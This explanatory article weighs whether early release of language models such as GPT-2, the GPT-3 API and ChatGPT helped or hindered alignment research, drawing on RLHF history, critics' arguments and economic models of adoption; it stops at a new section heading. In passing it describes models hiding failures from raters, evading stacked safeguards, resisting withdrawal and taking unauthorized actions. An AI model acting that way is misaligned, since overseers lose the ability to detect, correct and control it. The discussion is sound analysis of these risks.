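# Did early public deployment of language models speed up or slow down alignment research?

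## What was released, when, and what the question asks

From 2020 on, AI companies let the public use language models, which are systems that generate text, at a time when nobody knew how to make much stronger systems of the same kind safe. OpenAI first sold access to software developers, then opened its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the general public in November 2022. Researchers disagree about whether early release sped up or slowed down alignment research, which is work on making AI systems, including very capable ones, do what their developers and users intend. Defenders say real use supplied data and exposed failures that no laboratory would have found. Critics say early release set off a commercial race, which drew researchers into other work and left less time to solve the safety problems.

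### Language models, alignment and human feedback

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI trained its 2019 model, GPT-2, only to predict the next word from all the words before it, using the text of 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Training adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how likely each possible next word is. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. Because web pages contain summaries, translations and answers to questions, a model that predicts web pages well acquires some ability to write all three.

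A model trained to predict the next word on a web page may not do what a user wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how such a text would continue on a random page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the next-word objective "misaligned" for this reason. They wanted a model to act on its user's intentions, including ones users seldom state, such as that the answer be true and harmless.

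Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of sample requests, and the developers train the language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer.
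3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well.

Developers can repeat the last two steps with new rankings. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, partly using its customers' requests, and named the result InstructGPT. InstructGPT's answer about the Moon landing was that people went there, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

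RLHF trains a model towards what particular people approve of, in this case mostly OpenAI's researchers and about 40 contractors. Their approval is an imperfect guide. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, and acknowledged that this stage of training had no "source of truth" to check answers against. This weakness matters more if future systems do work that human raters cannot judge, and much alignment research concerns that case.

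RLHF, the method used to train InstructGPT, is also hard to classify as either alignment research or capabilities research, meaning work on making AI systems able to do more. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes InstructGPT as an attempt to make progress on long-term alignment, with no commercial motive at the start, and reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred it to plain GPT-3. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Leike wrote that the training can be thought of as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had. Someone who counts RLHF as alignment progress will therefore start with a more favourable view of early deployment than someone who sees it mainly as a way to make a product usable.

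### Chronology

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. Other researchers disputed this decision. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

**2020.** On 11 June OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI said it kept the weights private because income from the API would pay for research, few customers could run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service. Customers had to apply for access. The Next Web reported that the service began as a free trial (*OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020) and later that paid plans would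 start on 1 October.

**2021 to January 2022.** OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021. In November OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, by which time tens of thousands of developers were using the service. InstructGPT replaced plain GPT-3 as the default on 27 January 2022. The first competing models, including a large one from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had appeared in the summer of 2021, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*.

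On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The model came from a series that had finished training early that year, so the launch was new mainly in its conversational format and public access. OpenAI presented it as a step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing successive models and using what it learns from each to make the next safer.

Competitors followed within months. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Google released Bard in March. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude the same month. Downloadable models spread over the same period. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and continues with Llama 2 in July and the French company Mistral's first model in September.

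In July 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The number of people may be lower, since one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* raises this problem about a later figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December the best downloadable model was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

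The leading AI companies have become slower to release their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability, and that the US government ordered restrictions within days. By September OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing others, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

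### Four degrees of deployment

"Release" can mean several different things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four levels are enough to assess the effect on alignment research.

| Degree | Who can use the model | Example | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | New models in the weeks or months before launch | Full control |
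| Limited access through an interface | Approved customers, researchers or partners | GPT-3 in June 2020 | It can vet users, watch for misuse and cut people off |
| Mass public release | Anyone who signs up | ChatGPT | It can filter, monitor and withdraw, but cannot vet each user |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | GPT-2 from November 2019, Llama 2 | Almost none once copies circulate |

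Solaiman describes a trade-off along this range, in which greater openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system but makes misuse harder to track or stop. Users who download a model's weights can also weaken or remove its safety controls. A closed model can reach more people than an open one. Solaiman's *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025) contrasts a downloadable model that few people have the equipment or skill to run with a closed model that millions use through a simple interface.

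Most arguments about early release apply to only one or two of these degrees. If the benefit was learning what customers ask for, OpenAI was already getting it from the API well before ChatGPT. Researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings need its weights, which ChatGPT did not provide. Some failures may appear only when very many ordinary people use a system for months, which is a reason for mass release. Critics of a commercial race object chiefly to ChatGPT, while the objection that nobody can recall a dangerous model applies to downloadable weights. A person can therefore consistently approve of the GPT-3 API and regret ChatGPT.

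Companies can use a model internally without releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced future systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and warned that there seemed to be no rules for such use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may keep a model in-house for its whole life. Without early public release, companies could therefore have used strong models privately, with fewer outsiders able to examine them.

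### Two measures of "speeding up"

Alignment research can speed up in two senses. Its yearly pace is the progress made per calendar year. Its progress by a given capability level is the total made by the time AI reaches that level, whenever that happens. OpenAI was describing yearly pace when it said in *Lessons learned* that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Four years later, Anthropic's chief executive was concerned with progress by a given capability level when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

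For the risk from very capable systems, alignment progress by a given capability level matters more than progress per year, because people's safety depends on what is known when someone builds the system. Even fast research may not be finished by then.

The two measures can conflict, because early release may raise the pace of alignment research and also shorten the time available for it. As an invented example, suppose that without early release, alignment research would produce 1 unit of progress a year and AI would reach the level in question after 15 years, for a total of 15 units. Now suppose early release doubles the pace to 2 units a year.

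- If AI reaches the level after 8 years, the total is 16 units, slightly better than without early release.
- If AI reaches it after 7 years, the total is 14 units, slightly worse.

The yearly pace doubles in both cases, so the break-even point is seven and a half years, half of the original 15. If release multiplies the pace by *m* and divides the remaining time by *k*, it leads to more progress by the time the given level is reached only when *m* is greater than *k*. Since the pace doubles, *m* is 2, which is more than *k* in the 8-year case (about 1.9) but less than *k* in the 7-year case (about 2.1). Progress made before the release is the same with or without it, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

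If release raised the pace of alignment research by only 20 percent, cutting the time available from 15 years to 12.5 would cancel the benefit. If the time fell only to 14 years, even a 10 percent gain in pace would produce more research overall. At 1.1 units a year, 14 years gives 15.4 units, compared with 15 units from 15 years at the original pace.

These sums assume a constant pace, which probably makes early release look better than it should. Research may go faster in the last years before models reach a given level, because researchers have stronger models to study and to help them. If the unhurried world produced 1 unit a year for ten years and 2 a year for the last five, its total would be 20, clearly more than the 16 units in the 8-year case. The sums also treat all safety work as interchangeable, but a better spam filter can't replace a way to supervise systems that outperform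 their supervisors.

A developer can also try to get more alignment research done before reaching a given capability level by taking longer to reach it, even if the yearly pace of research stays the same. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. How much this delays the field depends on Anthropic's rivals, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

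### Why the answer needs a counterfactual

Alignment research is far larger and more practical in 2026 than it was in 2019, but that alone does not show that early release helped. Models grew stronger and computing power increased over the same years, and either change could have drawn people into safety work. To judge the effect of early release, one has to compare what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

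The answer depends largely on what early deployment is compared with. If only OpenAI had held back ChatGPT, another company might have launched something similar within a year, and the launch would then have had little effect on the pace of alignment research. If every developer had kept access limited until 2026, the difference would be large, but it is harder to see how the companies would have kept to such an arrangement. The GPT-2 episode offers some support for both views. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it did not stop others from developing the same capability. But nobody had publicly released a full-size version, and several teams had adopted staged release themselves, which suggests that one developer's restraint can influence others for at least a few months. However, GPT-2 earned little money, and such restraint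 would have been harder to sustain once chatbots had paying customers.

No single kind of evidence settles whether early deployment sped up or slowed down alignment research, so an answer has to draw on economic models of learning, histories of particular safety techniques, experiments on training data, and records of failures in deployed systems. Counts of published papers, figures on staff, money and computing power, and reconstructions of how AI development might have gone without ChatGPT help to show the drawbacks of early release as well as its benefits.

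## The case for early release and the case against it

OpenAI defended early release mainly in two documents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, and *How we think about safety and alignment* followed in March 2025. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's critics do not all reject the same parts of the argument, and some accept most of it for today's models.

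### OpenAI's argument

The argument for early release starts from how hard AI is to predict. Altman wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". In 2025 OpenAI said it did not assume that theory could predict every alignment problem, and that developers also had to go beyond laboratory experiments.

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is that real use reveals failures developers can't predict. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. This supports the argument, but it is weak evidence for releasing models to the public because the users were inside the company.

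Lessons from one system help with the next only if the two are similar enough. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can prepare only by practising on weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let developers learn from each one how to make the next safe. It thought people disagreed about ChatGPT's launch because those who expected sudden progress saw a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

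Altman also argued that society adapts better in small steps, because a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and pass regulations while "the stakes are relatively low". This could be true even if early release did nothing for alignment research. Gradual adaptation affects that research indirectly, for example if early experience with AI makes public funding or safety laws more likely.

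Altman also expected wider access to lead to "more and better research", with more people contributing ideas. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a reason to give safety researchers strong models, but that doesn't require a public release, because a company's own staff have the models beforehand and outsiders could get them by invitation.

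Altman also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, which is close to asking for more alignment progress by a given capability level. He named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible harm of deployment, and promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. The case for release therefore also depends on release helping safety research more than it shortens the time available. Neither document estimates either effect. Some defenders add that holding models back would only have let unused capabilities build up, leading to a jump later.

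### Failures that stay hidden

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth agrees that this works in most fields, and thinks humanity probably survives if it works for AI alignment. He therefore thinks disaster is most likely where the method fails, and wants safety research to concentrate on those cases. If he is right, a company could learn a lot from deployment and still make little progress on the most dangerous problems.

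Trial and error can fail because developers remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they make the software fail silently. He thinks RLHF has the same flaw. Human raters reward answers that look good, so training corrects the faults they notice and favours those they systematically overlook. This can happen even with weak models.

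People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and running the generator gives them no reason to ask.

The example of leaded petrol supports both sides. The fuel made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people emerged only after decades of large-scale use. No short laboratory test would have found the problem, and defenders of early release make the same argument about AI. Opponents can answer that the harm was done by the time wide use revealed it. Defenders can reply that releasing weak models first keeps the damage small, although this works only for problems that weak models already have.

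Another reply is that researchers can sometimes study hidden problems by experiment. For instance, they can deliberately build a model with a known flaw and check whether their methods find it. OpenAI wrote that when it cannot observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it looks for ways to study it safely, such as tests in secure environments. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it fully accepts human correction. It still concludes that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail. These replies defend trial and error, but developers could do most of the work they describe without a public release.

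Wentworth's advice about where to concentrate also assumes that developers will solve the problems that trial and error can solve. If they are in a hurry, they might not. In that case, learning about ordinary, visible failures would still reduce the risk of disaster, and so would having more time to fix them.

### Releases that cannot be undone

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to OpenAI's 2025 statement. He supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions, but objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to release. He thought it would be strange for a company to go ahead with a deployment if it is very unsure whether it is safe, particularly if the company can't reverse the decision or the system might become able to prevent a reversal. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy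 only if companies use it partly to work out "when to stop".

Mowshowitz would let companies be bolder with closed models, which they can withdraw, than with downloadable ones. But a closed model's weights may leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

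OpenAI accepted part of this objection in advance. It wrote that the risks of future models might become unacceptable, and that it might then limit them to trusted users, or release tools an AI had developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI and Mowshowitz largely agree on this point. They differ more over whether a company would recognise when to stop, which is harder if the worst failures are hidden. Economists have formal models of when it is better to wait before making an irreversible choice.

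### Whether lessons carry over to stronger models

Mowshowitz expects progress to be less smooth than OpenAI does. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of sudden change. He worries most about future changes, when greater capability could both make a safety method stop working and make the resulting failure more dangerous.

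OpenAI's answer to imperfect safeguards is to use several at once, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Mowshowitz doubts that they would fail independently, because the skills that let a model get around one would mostly let it get around the others. In a hypothetical case where each of four safeguards fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same ability defeats all of them.

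In Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one to the next. Releasing models more often would mainly shrink the steps the public sees, and a training run could still produce a large jump inside the company.

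OpenAI qualifies its own position on continuity in the 2025 statement, which calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. If each level brings new complexity, lessons from earlier models carry over only in part, and perhaps better for some techniques than for others.

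### The GPT-2 dispute

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking, saying it had held the model back in 2019 because it was treating the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly accused the company of rewriting history.

In February 2019 OpenAI said people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and was not sure it was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

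The decision divided researchers. Nolan reports that critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient, an AI magazine, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the full model. It also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

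In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, leaving time after each to study the effects, and would share the biggest versions privately with research partners. The three versions before the full model had 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

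OpenAI and its partners used the time for several studies:

- Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist material and showed that they could produce propaganda for four ideologies.
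- OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

OpenAI therefore released the full model with one of the main problems unsolved. By then other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

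In March 2025, Brundage argued that this process was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* quotes him denying that any of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI's 2019 explanation supports that denial, since it discusses misuse by people and does not mention a sudden jump to AGI.

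His claim of complete consistency is a little too strong. In February 2019 OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

Brundage also objected to judging the decision by its outcome. The original wording of OpenAI's post, which Mowshowitz quoted, called the caution "disproportionate", and Brundage asked what evidence there was for this at the time. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine. But if it had carried, to use an invented figure, a 1 in 20 chance of serious harm, a nine-month delay could have been sensible even though it would have looked unnecessary afterwards in 19 cases out of 20. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that a step-by-step release let OpenAI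 test whether they were justified while it could still withhold the larger versions, though it could not recall the smaller ones.

Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, drew a different lesson, that people can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison (2024) quotes his essay in *GPT-2 five years later*. The longer extract in *GPT2 five years on* shows that this period left Clark wary of policies based on very confident predictions of risk. He still thought that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019. His view supports OpenAI's premise that prediction is difficult. It also means that a lack of harm soon after a release is weak evidence that the original concern was wrong.

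Brundage worried more about the burden of proof, because he thought the 2025 statement encouraged a company to keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's statement also contains the opposite advice, that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", so it can be read differently. Still, a company that treats its past caution as a mistake may be less cautious in the future.

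GPT-2 is also weaker evidence for learning from public use than its role in this argument suggests. The most informative results came from surveys and experiments by OpenAI and its partners, some of them on versions the public did not yet have. The main finding from public use was that nobody had found strong evidence of misuse.

### Commercial interest and competition

Mowshowitz described OpenAI's iterative deployment as "primarily a business case". He agreed that safety considerations supported it for the time being, but thought this was essentially a coincidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like "marketing". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

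A commercial motive affects how far outsiders should rely on a company's own account of what deployment taught it, since the company holds most of the records and chooses which to publish. Its arguments may still be correct. In 2023 Altman answered concerns about profit by pointing to OpenAI's controlling nonprofit and its cap on investors' returns, but OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, acknowledged that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a more practical safeguard, a neutral board that would choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

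What a company does when caution would set it back is better evidence of its motives than what it says. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that were guiding the pace of development. This fits Altman's promise to change course if the risks grew. But the change followed a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, so it does not show that OpenAI could recognise the need to change course before something went wrong.

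Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had misunderstood the disagreement over ChatGPT. In his view, the launch mattered mainly because it greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI capital, and helped turn it into a product company. Those effects do not depend on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. He added that rivals can learn from a released model, and that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready influences other companies too. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of a race in 2023 but left it out of its 2025 explanation of the dispute. A person could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about learning from use and still think ChatGPT left alignment research worse off.

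### Which premises can be checked

Nobody can yet check whether progress will stay gradual until systems are far stronger than today's, or whether today's safety methods will work on those systems. How much risk of irreversible disaster to accept in return for faster learning is partly a question of values. The other main premises are empirical, at least for existing models.

| Premise | What would test it |
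|---|---|
| Developers cannot predict important failures | Whether researchers had described a failure before users met it |
| Use reveals failures that tests miss | Who found each failure, and whether it took internal use, limited access or mass release |
| What developers learn from use improves safety | The history of safety techniques, and experiments that compare training with and without real users' data |
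| Lessons carry over to stronger models | Whether methods from one generation of models still work on the next |
| Wider access produces more alignment research | Counts of papers and researchers, and which models they studied |
| Some failures stay hidden during use | How long known failures went unnoticed, and whether testers can find flaws planted on purpose |
| Release hastens capabilities more than it helps safety | Changes in funding, staff, computing power and the pace of AI progress after ChatGPT |
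| Commercial interest drives release decisions | Whether companies hold models back when doing so costs them money |

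## Economic models of learning by doing and learning by waiting

The case for early release depends on the claim that using AI reveals things that studying it does not. Economists call this learning by doing, where knowledge comes from making or using something and so grows with the scale of use. In learning by waiting, knowledge grows with time and study, regardless of how many people use the technology. Since 2023, economists have built models of AI adoption on each assumption, and the best speed of adoption differs greatly between them.

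### Learning curves in industry

The idea of learning by doing comes largely from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Paul Wright found that each airframe took less labour to build than the ones before it. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, gives the usual form of the rule, in which the hours for the *N*th airframe are proportional to *N* to the power of −1/3. Each doubling of output therefore cuts the hours per airframe by about 20 percent, so the eighth airframe takes half as long as the first and the thousandth a tenth. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience and had better tools.

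The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this finding in 1962. Earlier models had assumed that technical progress came with time. Arrow called such projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that they gave governments nothing to act on. If progress comes from experience, a policy that changes how much people make or use also changes how fast they learn. Arrow also concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. If he was right, a company learns from another million users only when they bring it unfamiliar problems.

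It is hard to tell from data whether experience or time makes costs fall. Suppose a factory's total output doubles every year and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent. Costs then fall by 20 percent a year, and the date predicts them as well as total output does. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes a comparison of 62 data series for different products, in which a rule based on total output did only marginally better than a rule based on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that total output usually grows so smoothly that it is hard to distinguish from time. The rule based on output would clearly do better only if output grew unevenly.

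Jovanovic (1995) notes that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investment, such as training workers when a product is new. The same problem affects claims about learning from AI use, because use, spending and computing power grew together after 2020. Better models also attract more users, so safety and use could rise together even if use taught developers nothing.

Even a genuine learning curve for costs does not show that an industry becomes safer with experience. A factory can count the labour hours spent on every airframe, but harm from a product may appear years later or affect people who never bought it.

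### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Some of the industries that had already switched would then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

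In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the probability that one is coming. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

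The crucial assumption is that learning happens at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Early adopters therefore learn nothing extra, and they risk being stuck with a harmful technology. The best policy is to begin adoption in the industries where the possible damage is smallest and let the others follow as confidence grows.

Full adoption can take decades. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and that damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

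A better technology should spread more slowly only when the possible damage is larger than the benefit. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Another is that when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

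Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the industries where it could do the most harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption about learning for simplicity, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The GPT-2 release gives this some support, because OpenAI listed the main ways people might misuse the model months before it released the full version. The assumption is less convincing for failures that arise only after long contact with ordinary users. They concede that early adoption might help people learn about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few industries, but add that it might also increase the risks.

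The model also leaves out the critics' main objection to ChatGPT, which is that early adoption can start a race. It assumes that the new technology improves at a fixed rate however many people use it. If early adoption could start a race in the model, the argument for going slowly would be stronger.

### If knowledge comes only with use

The economist Joshua Gans thinks many harms cannot be found in advance. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he argues that if people can discover harms only through real use, society should generally adopt AI faster to find them sooner. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology when they find a problem.

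Gans's January 2024 draft sets out a two-period model in which a planner, representing society as a whole, chooses what share of possible users adopt AI in each period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share who adopt it then, so full adoption makes discovery certain.

To illustrate the effect, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. The planner weights the second period by 0.9 because it comes later. Let *p* be the probability that AI is harmful.

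If the planner learns nothing from the first period, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 4*p* per period, which is positive when *p* is below 0.25.

Now suppose that the planner learns from use and can reverse adoption. Full adoption in the first period is still worth 1 − 4*p*, but it also reveals the truth. With probability 1 − *p* AI is safe, and everyone goes on using it for a benefit of 1. Otherwise everyone stops, and the second period is worth nothing. The total is

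1 − 4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 1.9 − 4.9*p*,

which is positive up to a probability of about 0.39. At *p* = 0.3, for instance, the planner should accept an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period to gain 0.63 in the second. In general the limit is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but its own expression for expected value leads to the plus sign.)

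If adoption is irreversible, a share *x* of users who adopt in the first period must continue in the second, even if AI proves harmful. Everyone else adopts in the second period if no harm has appeared. The expected total is then

(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 4*p*) + 2.7*p* · *x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is what adoption would be worth if nobody learned anything, and the rest is the value of learning. The figure 2.7 is the avoidable net loss of 3 multiplied by 0.9. The chance of discovering a harm rises with *x*, but only the remaining share, 1 − *x*, can act on the discovery. Learning is therefore worth nothing if nobody adopts, because nobody discovers the harm, or if everyone adopts, because nobody can avoid it.

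At *p* = 0.2 the total becomes 0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*x*², which is highest when *x* is about 0.69. Full adoption is best only if *p* is below about 0.15.

| | Full adoption is best up to *p* = | Best first-period adoption at *p* = 0.2 | Expected value at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.25 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Learning from use, reversible | 0.39 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Learning from use, irreversible | 0.15 | 69% | 0.43 |

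In this example, the ability to stop matters more than the ability to learn. Learning adds 0.54 to the expected value if people can stop using the technology, but only 0.05 if they can't.

Even with irreversibility, a planner who thinks harm slightly too likely to justify adoption may still want some people to try AI, in the hope of learning that it is safer than expected. If the probability of harm, *p*, is 0.25, adoption would only break even without learning, but with learning it is best for half of people to adopt in the first period. Above about 0.29, it is better not to adopt.

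The gap between the reversible and irreversible cases widens when the future is given more weight. Gans gives the second period less weight than the first, although the second could represent many more years. If the second period had ten times the weight of the first, full adoption would be worthwhile up to a probability of 0.79 in the reversible case, but best only below 0.03 in the irreversible one. Both sides of the debate about early release can therefore appeal to the long-term future, depending on whether they think companies and governments could change course.

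Very large harms leave less room for experiment. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, with the second period still weighted at 0.9, the reversible limit would be only 1.9 percent, compared with 1 percent without learning.

The draft also covers the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, which Gans calls "lab learning". Lab learning gives no reason to speed up or slow down if adoption is reversible, because the planner learns the same amount either way, but it favours delay if adoption is irreversible. With *p* = 0.2, waiting for one period is better than full adoption if laboratory work has a probability above about 0.37 of finding an existing harm. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly about how good laboratories are at finding problems.

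Gans expects laboratory studies to be poor at finding harms that depend on how people react. Researchers can study a teaching tool's direct effects in a laboratory, for example, but not how schools and students would change their habits over several years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and job losses as examples. It describes the case for a pause as "a case for learning about those harms during the pause". These examples concern AI's effects on society more than alignment. Laboratory studies may be better at detecting whether a model hides its mistakes, since researchers can set the task and check the answer.

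### What can be reversed

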